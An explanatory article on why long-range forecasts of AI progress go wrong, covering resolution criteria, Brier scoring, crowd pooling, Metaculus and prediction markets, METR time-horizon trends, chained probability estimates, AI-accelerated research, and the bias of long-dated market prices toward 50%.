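# Long-range forecasts of AI-driven change: why they go wrong and how prediction markets and forecasting platforms are used and misused

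## What AI forecasts are and where the published numbers come from

A long-range forecast is a statement about something ten or more years away. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when machines will reach some level of ability and what will happen to work, growth and safety once they do. The milestone that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work, though every forecast defines it differently. People who plan for advanced AI take their numbers from betting markets, websites that collect probabilities from volunteers, panels of forecasters with good records, surveys of researchers and written scenarios. The numbers look alike in print, but these sources produce them in quite different ways, and how much a reader can rely on a number depends on how it was produced.

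### Probabilities, dates and questions

A probability forecast expresses how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%. Someone who gives each of many events a 70% chance expects about three in ten of them not to happen.

Many AI questions concern when and not whether, and a single year is a poor answer to those. A forecaster spreads her probability over the calendar instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she puts 25% on a machine passing some test before 2031, 25% on the years from 2031 to 2037, 25% on 2038 to 2059, and the last 25% on 2060 or later, including never. Her median is the start of 2038, the point by which she thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. The middle half of her probability runs from 2031 to 2060. A headline that gives only "2038" drops a one-in-four chance of arrival within about four years and an equal chance of a wait of more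 than three decades. (She could not give an average date even if she wanted to, since part of her probability sits on "never". That is one reason forecasters quote medians.)

The forecasting site Metaculus collects dates in this form. Its users draw a distribution over a window of time and, if the window has an open end, can also put probability beyond it. One question was when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would first fly. The window closed on March 29, 2022 with no flight, so the official answer was "later than that".

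A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known, and the forecast horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning that answer. The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking instead about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert prediction since the 1980s, uses a stricter standard called the clairvoyance test. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean.

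Rewriting a vague idea this way also changes its subject. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed. He asked two automated forecasters how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human forecaster with a strong record gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The system that answered 7% gave as one reason that the United States has no routine count of colds, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate. Its forecast may therefore be low partly because of poor statistics rather than the medical difficulty of reducing colds. Forecasts of AI milestones can have the same problem when the milestone depends on somebody running a particular test.

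Even carefully written questions fail fairly often. Metaculus marks a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question did not hold. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the platform's historical annulment rate at about 8%, which is reasonable given how unpredictable events are. They work for FutureSearch, which sells automated forecasts, and were showing that their own question-writing system did better.

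### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it does not. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

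Because the gap is squared, a forecaster does best on average by reporting honestly. If the true probability is p and she states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is a penalty for stating anything other than the true probability, and it is zero only when q equals p.

A raw score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Alexander points out that a perfect hit rate on whether the sun will rise is no achievement, and the same applies to Brier scores. In the set of 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, about 29% of the events happened. Answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.21, so the baseline for that set is 0.21 rather than 0.25. The best AI model they tested scored 0.134. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.127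 for the combined forecasts of Metaculus users over all questions, but the two question sets differ, so the gap doesn't show which forecaster is better.

Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for her other probabilities. Someone who answers 29% to every question in that set is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

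Both measures need many questions. Each question yields "only a single draw", as Bosse and colleagues put it, because the event either happens or does not, and its probability cannot be observed. If the true probability of each event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.22. On a single question, the worse forecaster scores better whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. After a hundred independent questions of this kind, she still has more than a one in ten chance of being ahead. It takes roughly 340 questions before the expected gap between the two is twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a difference from noise.

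This arithmetic is a problem for AI forecasting because a prediction of when AGI will arrive produces only one outcome. Adding more questions helps less than it seems to, because the answers to ten questions about what AI will do by 2035 mostly depend on how fast the technology advances, so they count for far fewer than ten independent questions.

### Why forecasters pool their numbers

Nearly every published figure combines many people's forecasts. Metaculus takes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Pooling works because it reduces random error. Suppose each person's estimate misses the truth by a shared error b plus a random personal error of typical size s. The average of n such estimates has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. If s is 20 percentage points, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the random part of the error to 2 points.

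Adding forecasters does not reduce b, the bias they share. If everyone's forecast is 10 points too high, the crowd's forecast is also 10 points too high. Metaculus says the wisdom of crowds works "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". That condition is hard to meet in AI forecasting because participants tend to read the same charts and essays. Close agreement among them may reflect shared sources rather than a correct answer.

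Averaging can also produce a forecast that is too moderate. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish disagreement that comes from noise, for which a simple average is enough, from disagreement that comes from people knowing different things. Two forecasters might start at 50% and each move to 70% after finding independent pieces of evidence. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 84%. More elaborate methods try to correct for this by using how far each person has moved from a common starting point, often the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable past cases.

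### Markets, platforms, panels, surveys and scenarios

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, a winning contract pays $1, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance, as Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* explains. The pursuit of profit keeps the price near what traders believe. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to make 20 cents on each contract she buys at 40 cents, and her buying pushes the price up. But prices match traders' beliefs only roughly. In *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026), Dartmouth College economist Eric Zitzewitz says that some institutions trade against small traders' habit of overpaying for long shots. The price is also harder to read as a probability when the payout is years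 away, because a trader's money is tied up until then.

Manifold runs on play money, and anyone can open a market there on anything. That makes it a likely place to find a forecast on an obscure AI question, but the person who wrote the resolution criteria may have given them little thought.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a prediction market, although people often call it one. Users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines their forecasts and keeps a record of each user's scores. Gaia Dempsey, then its chief executive, objected to the comparison in an essay for Metaculus. She argued that markets exist to find a price and their traders want profit, while her platform was built for understanding, and she cited research in which forecasting platforms had beaten markets. *Prediction Market FAQ*, on Alexander's blog, takes nearly the opposite view and advises readers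 who cannot tell which expert to trust to trust a prediction market instead. Dempsey and Alexander are each promoting a method they like. The distinction matters because a journalist who cites a Metaculus median as evidence that "the markets expect AGI in 2033" wrongly implies that people staked money on that forecast. Metaculus does pay cash prizes in many of its tournaments, but for accuracy over a set of questions, not for a position on one.

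Superforecasters are people chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The idea grew out of Tetlock's research, and two organisations connected with him, the company Good Judgment Inc and the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, recruit such people for panels. They have earned their reputation, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. Their accuracy on those questions does not show whether they can forecast well ten or twenty years ahead.

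Expert surveys select people for their knowledge of AI rather than their forecasting record. A researcher typically fills in the survey once and never receives a score. Her answers may draw on knowledge that no volunteer forecaster has, but they may also be the first probabilities she has ever written down.

A written scenario is a dated story of how events might unfold. Its detail makes it vivid but also unlikely to come true as written. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. Some authors attach probabilities to their dates, and those can be scored like any others. When they do not, readers cannot tell whether a date is the authors' median, their most likely single year or merely a year they thought worth worrying about. Automated forecasters built on language models now also produce numerical forecasts on almost any question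 a user types in.

### How large the platforms were in 2026

Prediction markets grew very fast in 2026. Pew Research Center found that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) put their combined July total at $53 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put October trading across prediction markets at a record $123.6 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the industry because it joined the October funding round that valued Kalshi at $40 billion, up from $22 billion in May (HedgeCo.Net, *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation*, 2026).

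These totals are much bigger than the sums people actually paid, because the usual method counts every contract at its $1 face value, even if the buyer paid two cents. Measured in cash, October's trading came to $22.7 billion and open contracts to $3.1 billion. The gap is widest for parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen. Kalshi reported $3.01 billion of trading on one record Saturday in September. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, traced 38% of it to long-shot parlays on which customers had staked $4.1 million in total, less than half a cent for each dollar of those parlays' reported volume. Over the whole third quarter, parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in trading, according to Gouker (2026), *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*. Polymarket's American exchange traded about $14.8 billion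 in October, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs*.

Very little of this money is traded on AI. Chernikova reports that sports contracts and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency have accounted for about 90% of trading on both big exchanges since July 2024. Contracts on AI milestones compete for most of the rest with contracts on the weather and on which words a public figure will say. Traders will commit money to a question two years off if it is famous enough. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) counted $3.1 billion already traded on the 2028 elections, more than the $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms. But heavy trading on presidential candidates doesn't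 make the price of a thinly traded AGI contract more accurate.

Many people bet on prediction markets, but most bet small amounts. In the Scripps News poll *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading*, 19% of Americans said they had placed a bet on one. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) examined nearly 12,000 active Polymarket accounts. The median account made 46 trades in six weeks and the average trade was worth $6.50, while 11% of accounts made a thousand trades or more.

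The platforms without real money are harder to measure. Manifold has more than a million markets, according to *Manifold vs Metaculus*, a comparison by Prediction Markets World, and most of them must have had little attention. Metaculus describes its community only as "thousands of forecasters", and fewer answer any one question about AI.

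## Why AI-driven change is hard to predict ten years ahead

Better scoring and larger crowds can improve forecasts about AI in the late 2030s only to a limited extent. Weak incentives and the years-long wait for answers make these forecasts worse, but much of the difficulty comes from the subject itself and would remain even if every forecaster were honest and well paid.

### Small errors in a growth rate

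METR, a nonprofit, publishes the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. (This is different from how long the AI runs and from the forecast horizon.) Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about four minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

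Suppose two forecasters agree on today's figure, but one expects it to double every four months and the other every seven. Over two years, the first predicts a 64-fold increase and the second an 11-fold increase, so their forecasts differ by a factor of about six. Over ten years, the first predicts a roughly billion-fold increase (2³⁰) and the second an increase of about 145,000-fold, so their forecasts differ by a factor of about 7,400. The ratio between two such forecasts after t months is 2^(t/a − t/b), where a and b are the doubling times in months. For doubling times of four and seven months, this ratio doubles about every nine months.

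METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the period measured. It found a doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025, which it rounds to seven months, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

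Forecasters who saw a slow long-run trend and a fast recent one tended to split the difference. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to having done this in early 2025, after which progress followed the faster trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the same compromise a year later. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised that to a median of 24. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports. That is tenfold a year. (METR had added much longer tasks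 by then, with mostly estimated human times, so the comparison with the 24-hour forecast is loose.)

There had been a decent reason to expect a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued early in 2026 that the pace was fast because companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Growth would probably ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the budget.

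The 7,400-fold figure overstates the problem for anyone predicting when AI will reach a given capability. Getting from a five-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 8.6 doublings, or just under three years at the faster rate and five at the slower. The wait is 75% longer at the slower rate, however distant the target. Compounding has its full effect on predictions of what AI will be able to do in a fixed year, such as 2036.

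### Why test scores stay flat and then jump

Many AI tests report the percentage of problems solved, and that percentage does not rise in a straight line when ability does. The version of METR's method that Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline links the two with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, α the model's ability, t the task's length in human time, and β the rate at which success falls off on longer tasks. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. If α rises by the same amount every six months, the odds multiply by the same factor every six months.

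Suppose an AI system scores 1% on a hypothetical test whose problems are all equally hard, and its odds of success triple every six months. Its scores would be 1%, 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71%, 88% and 96%. In the first year the score rises by seven points, and people may reasonably say that AI can hardly do the task. In the next eighteen months it rises by 63 points, and the same people may report a breakthrough, even though the underlying rate of progress has not changed.

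Todd says a second reason for forecasting too low was treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a steady logarithmic trend it is as big a step as 10% to 20%. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The doubling rule works only near the bottom of the scale, since a score of 60% can't double. Doubling the odds instead takes a score from 50% to about 67%.

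Still, equal steps on METR's logarithmic chart do not always represent equal amounts of progress, so a trend that is steady on that scale may not be steady on another. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A model therefore moves from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

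### From capability to social change

Forecasting AI's effect on jobs or economic growth requires more than forecasting what AI will be able to do. Developers have to build a capable system, make it reliable and make it cheaper than the alternative. Firms then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it, and the law has to let them. The chances of these six steps multiply, so if each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. Two people who differ by only ten points on each step can therefore disagree about whether the overall change is more likely than not.

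The gap between the first two steps is already large. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, because METR's test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work usually depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capability.

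Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as the one Google observed, which was about nine minutes. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR horizons and because some tasks that employees give to an AI may be impossible. But the direction of the gap agrees with Hong's result and with METR's own warning.

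*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) took the chain method furthest. It defines transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and lists ten things that must happen first. Its estimates include 60% for finding the algorithms, 40% for getting machines to learn faster than people, 16% for running them at under $25 an hour, 60% for cheap, capable robots and 70% for avoiding derailment by regulation. Multiplying all ten estimates gives a 0.4% chance.

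They admit that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two ways it can go wrong. First, it can overlook alternative routes. If each of the six 80% steps above has an alternative that works half the time when the main route fails, each step becomes 90% likely and the product doubles to 53%. Second, it can treat the steps as independent when they share causes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be generally easy, with every step succeeding 95% of the time, or generally hard, with every step succeeding 65% of the time. Each step is 80% likely overall, but all six succeed about 41% of the time, compared with 26% if the steps were independent.

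Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided both errors. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today. It is hard to know whether they adjusted enough, because nobody has practice at judging how likely a tenth event is given nine others that have never happened. Halving the chance of failure at every step is a generous assumption, but it raises their estimate from 0.4% to about 12%, which shows how much the headline figure depends on all ten guesses being about right.

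### Which past cases to compare with

Forecasters who distrust a detailed chain usually turn to base rates, and then they have to choose a reference class. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) gives the example of someone thinking of starting a company. She could look at the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, of her friends' startups, or of her own past projects. These are all sensible comparisons, but they give different numbers.

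With AI, the candidate comparisons are much further apart. If AI is an ordinary technology, the relevant cases are technologies such as electricity and computers, which took decades to spread through the economy. If it resembles the industrial revolution, there are only one or two cases, depending on whether the invention of farming counts, which is too few for a reliable base rate. If nothing comparable has ever happened, there is no base rate. Nguyen and Fithian cite two well-known works from 2025 as opposite ends of this disagreement: *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. More data on current models won't resolve the disagreement quickly, because both sides can accept the same test results and still disagree about which past cases AI resembles.

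Even a mechanical forecasting rule can depend on a starting year that the forecaster has to choose without help from the rule. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without it, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, when the field of AI got its name, gives 70 years without AGI and about a 12% chance of it in the next ten. Counting from 2012, when the current approach of training large neural networks took off, gives 14 years and a 40% chance.

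Experience with short questions may push forecasters towards the comparison that implies the least change. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, which takes 50 years on average, a forecaster who always answers "about zero" will have a better record than one who correctly answers 2%. After ten years, there is still an 82% chance that the worse forecaster is ahead. Assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for questions that resolve within months, but nobody has scored enough ten-year AI forecasts to know whether it is a good habit for those too.

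### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Forecasters cannot extrapolate progress on a task where every model scores zero, because there is no trend to extend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that past progress is often the best guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks it already performs at some minimal level. When AI cannot perform a task at all, he argues, forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of today's AI.

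Erdil gives several examples of that assumption failing. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write a procedure for every contingency, but within a few years neural networks were learning tasks for which nobody could write one. A popular view among economists in the late 2010s treated AI as cheap prediction, but later systems could also write and draw. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, listing what AI could and couldn't do, left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, the abilities people cared most about by 2025.

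Economists can make the same mistake by holding a single number fixed. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of the estimate, about 20% of work by wages is exposed to language models, 23% of that would be worth automating, and automating it would cut its cost by about 15%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 20% describes the language models of the time, and the forecast keeps it fixed for a decade while the technology changes.

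Erdil instead reasons from the human brain, which proves that a machine with its resources could do the work. Companies already have about as much computing power as a brain uses, and enough to train a system on a lifetime's experience, but they lack an equally good algorithm. Evolution produced the brain's algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil treats each tenfold increase between those totals as equally likely to be the one that yields such an algorithm. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of at least fifteen such steps, which gives about a 20% chance of finding one by then. He halves that to allow for error in the model.

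This method gives an answer where trend-fitting gives none, but the answer depends heavily on assuming equal likelihood, for which there is little evidence. Moving the upper limit would also change the answer in proportion. So the argument against extrapolating is stronger than the case for any particular alternative.

Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. METR's latest work shows this difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that need judgment, including one that asked models to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of these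 evaluations useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. These two verbal grades show progress, but they can't be used to estimate a doubling time.

AI can also suddenly become able to do tasks it couldn't do before. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems the month before, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

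### When AI helps to build AI

Unlike most technologies, AI may speed up its own development considerably. If it does, forecasters can no longer infer its growth rate from past growth.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence that this has begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. METR's central estimate was that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

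Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speedup, to four to nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

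The pace of later AI progress depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year. If every later doubling also takes a year, ten of them take ten years. If each takes 20% less time than the one before, ten take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% longer, because ideas get harder to find, ten take 26 years. Nobody has measured the change in doubling time well enough to choose among these paths, and they look much alike in the first months.

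Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first link. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would have prevented any large speed-up, though the shortage could still limit progress later. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), also cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its researchers' rising output of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

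Formal models have the same uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows the efficiency of AI on a fixed task to grow from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Its range for how well plentiful research inputs can make up for scarce ones starts at zero, which means the scarcest input determines the rate of progress. A ten-year projection from such a model can look precise only if its author picks one value from each range.

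### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast about AI, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts, because governments and companies may act on it. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody prepares, and every ten percentage points of published risk lead to precautions that lower the real risk by five points. If a panel publishes 40%, the precautions cut the real risk to 20%, half the published figure. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 27%, and the panel could not find it by studying the disaster alone, because it depends on how people respond to the forecast.

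If a decade passes without the harm that a forecast warned of, we can't tell from the outcome whether the warning was wrong or whether people prevented the harm by heeding it. Sempere considers asking forecasters how likely the harm would be if nobody took precautions, but points out that this question never resolves if people do take them.

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped start advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They presume that it also convinced many people that investing in AI would bring returns, and those people's money would speed development up. So the same chart may already be raising the odds of both regulation and faster growth, and METR can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

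### Possibilities nobody listed

Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, starts with a list of hypotheses. Each gets a prior probability, and evidence shifts belief towards the ones that predicted it best. The method cannot shift belief to a hypothesis missing from the list.

New evidence can even make a forecaster more confident in a wrong answer. For example, she might think a coin is equally likely to have a 30% or a 50% chance of landing heads, when the true chance is 90%. If she then sees 18 heads in 20 tosses, correct use of Bayes' rule leaves her 99.98% sure that the coin is fair, because the evidence strongly favours 50% over 30% and she considered no other options.

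Sempere suspects that AI is a subject where forecasters' lists of possible outcomes can leave out the one that happens. His main example is the rise of large language models, which observers in general did not foresee. Neither did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had thought about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. A forecaster can, and probably should, assign some probability to "something I haven't thought of", but no specific predictions follow from that possibility, so she can't tell which evidence should make it more likely. Sempere does not conclude that people should give up on probabilities. He thinks scenario planning could be worse, because scenarios may rest on even more assumptions about how events will unfold and give their writers no way to notice when all of them are poor.

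### What has been predictable

However, some inputs to AI have followed very regular trends. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) examined 47 leading models from 2010 to 2024 and found that the computing power used to train them doubled every 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5. The trend fit the data with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Over ten years, the growth projected from the two ends of that interval differs by only a factor of about three, far less than the earlier factor of 7,400.

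METR's measure is rougher, but its growth rate is more reliable than its individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a broader case for extrapolation, noting that it has worked reasonably well in related fields such as computer chips and that forecasters can check several independent trends against one another.

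These narrow intervals assume that the trend continues, but forecasters cannot tell by extrapolation when it will stop, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its data because small differences in the early points would give very different ceilings. Still, computing power must reach some limit. Ten more years of doubling every 5.3 months would multiply it about 6.5 million times. Even if chips became a hundred times more cost-efficient, the most that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected within fifteen years, the equivalent of today's $100 million training run would cost $6.5 trillion. Either the trend slows within the decade or hardware improves far faster than they expected.

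Regular inputs have also been a better guide to AI's abilities than to its effects on society. In March 2025 Todd predicted that the four main drivers of progress, including larger training runs and more reinforcement learning, would keep working until 2028, and they were still working in October 2026. His 2025 forecasts of AI's capabilities were mostly too low, but he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

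## How markets and scoring rules handle questions that resolve years later

Traders in a prediction market correct a mistaken price only when they can profit from it, and on a ten-year question the profit may be too small to justify the wait. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and money elsewhere earns 5% a year. At that rate 61 cents grows to $1 in ten years, so a guaranteed dollar then is worth 61 cents now. A trader who thinks AGI is 60% likely will pay at most 37 cents for YES (60% of 61 cents) and at most 25 cents for NO, the contract that pays if AGI has not arrived. One of the two always pays $1, so a NO price of 25 cents corresponds to a YES price of 75 cents. She therefore has no reason to bet if YES trades anywhere from 37 to 75 cents.

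The distortion is larger for unlikely events. If the trader thinks an event has a 2% chance, NO is almost sure to pay out, but she will still pay only 60 cents for it. YES can therefore trade near 40 cents without her betting against it, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will overstate her estimate twentyfold.

| Years until the contract pays | Value today of a certain $1 | YES prices that a trader who believes 60% leaves alone | Highest YES price that a trader who believes 2% leaves alone |
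|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 cents | 57–62 cents | 7 cents |
| 5 | 78 cents | 47–69 cents | 23 cents |
| 10 | 61 cents | 37–75 cents | 40 cents |
| 20 | 38 cents | 23–85 cents | 63 cents |

These figures assume that the exchange pays no interest and that she holds the contract to the end.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how the cost of tying up money affects a whole market. Traders whose beliefs lie near the price stay out. In the ten-year example, at a price of 50 cents, only people who put the chance below 19% or above 81% trade. The price also drifts towards 50 cents, so long-dated prices should be too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. At 80 cents, a buyer of YES ties up four times as much money as a buyer of NO, so waiting costs her four times as much. More YES buyers therefore stay out, and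 the price falls. Below 50 cents, NO buyers tie up more money, so more of them stay out and the price rises.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO traded at around 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price would earn about 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year, roughly what a savings account paid. But NO at 96 cents leaves YES at about 4 cents, which looks like a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Polymarket lets traders swap one YES and one NO for $1 immediately, according to its *Positions & Tokens* page, so if YES cost nothing and NO cost 96 cents, anyone could buy the pair and make 4 cents. Traders therefore can't discount the near-certain outcome without raising the price of the unlikely one.

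### How accurate long-dated prices have been

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 1,787 markets and about 513,000 transactions from Intrade, then a leading exchange. When a contract traded at 20 cents, the event happened 15.3% of the time, and at 80 cents it happened 87.4% of the time. This bias toward 50 cents was much stronger in politics, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. As they had predicted, it was also stronger for trades made more than 100 days before the contract expired. Heavier trading did not reduce it. They concluded that a market on an event a year or more away will either fail to produce a price or produce a biased one.

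People traded long-dated contracts at prices very close to zero or $1, and those prices were fairly accurate, even though the model implies that nobody should trade there. Page and Clemen suggest that the traders who remain at those prices may enjoy gambling or want to influence the published price. That is awkward for anyone who relies on such prices, because the theory assumes that traders want to make money.

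A much larger study finds the same drift on today's exchanges. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to fit the relation

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price.

If a is close to zero, a slope b of 1 means prices are calibrated, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average b rose from 0.99 for trades in the last hour before closing to 1.32 for trades made more than a month ahead, and to 1.73 for political contracts at that distance. Using the 1.73 slope alone, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 81%, and a price of 10 cents to about 2%. Entertainment contracts did not show this bias toward 50%, and Le attributes roughly half of the raw variation in b to estimation noise, so these results don't justify applying the same corrections mechanically to an AI contract.

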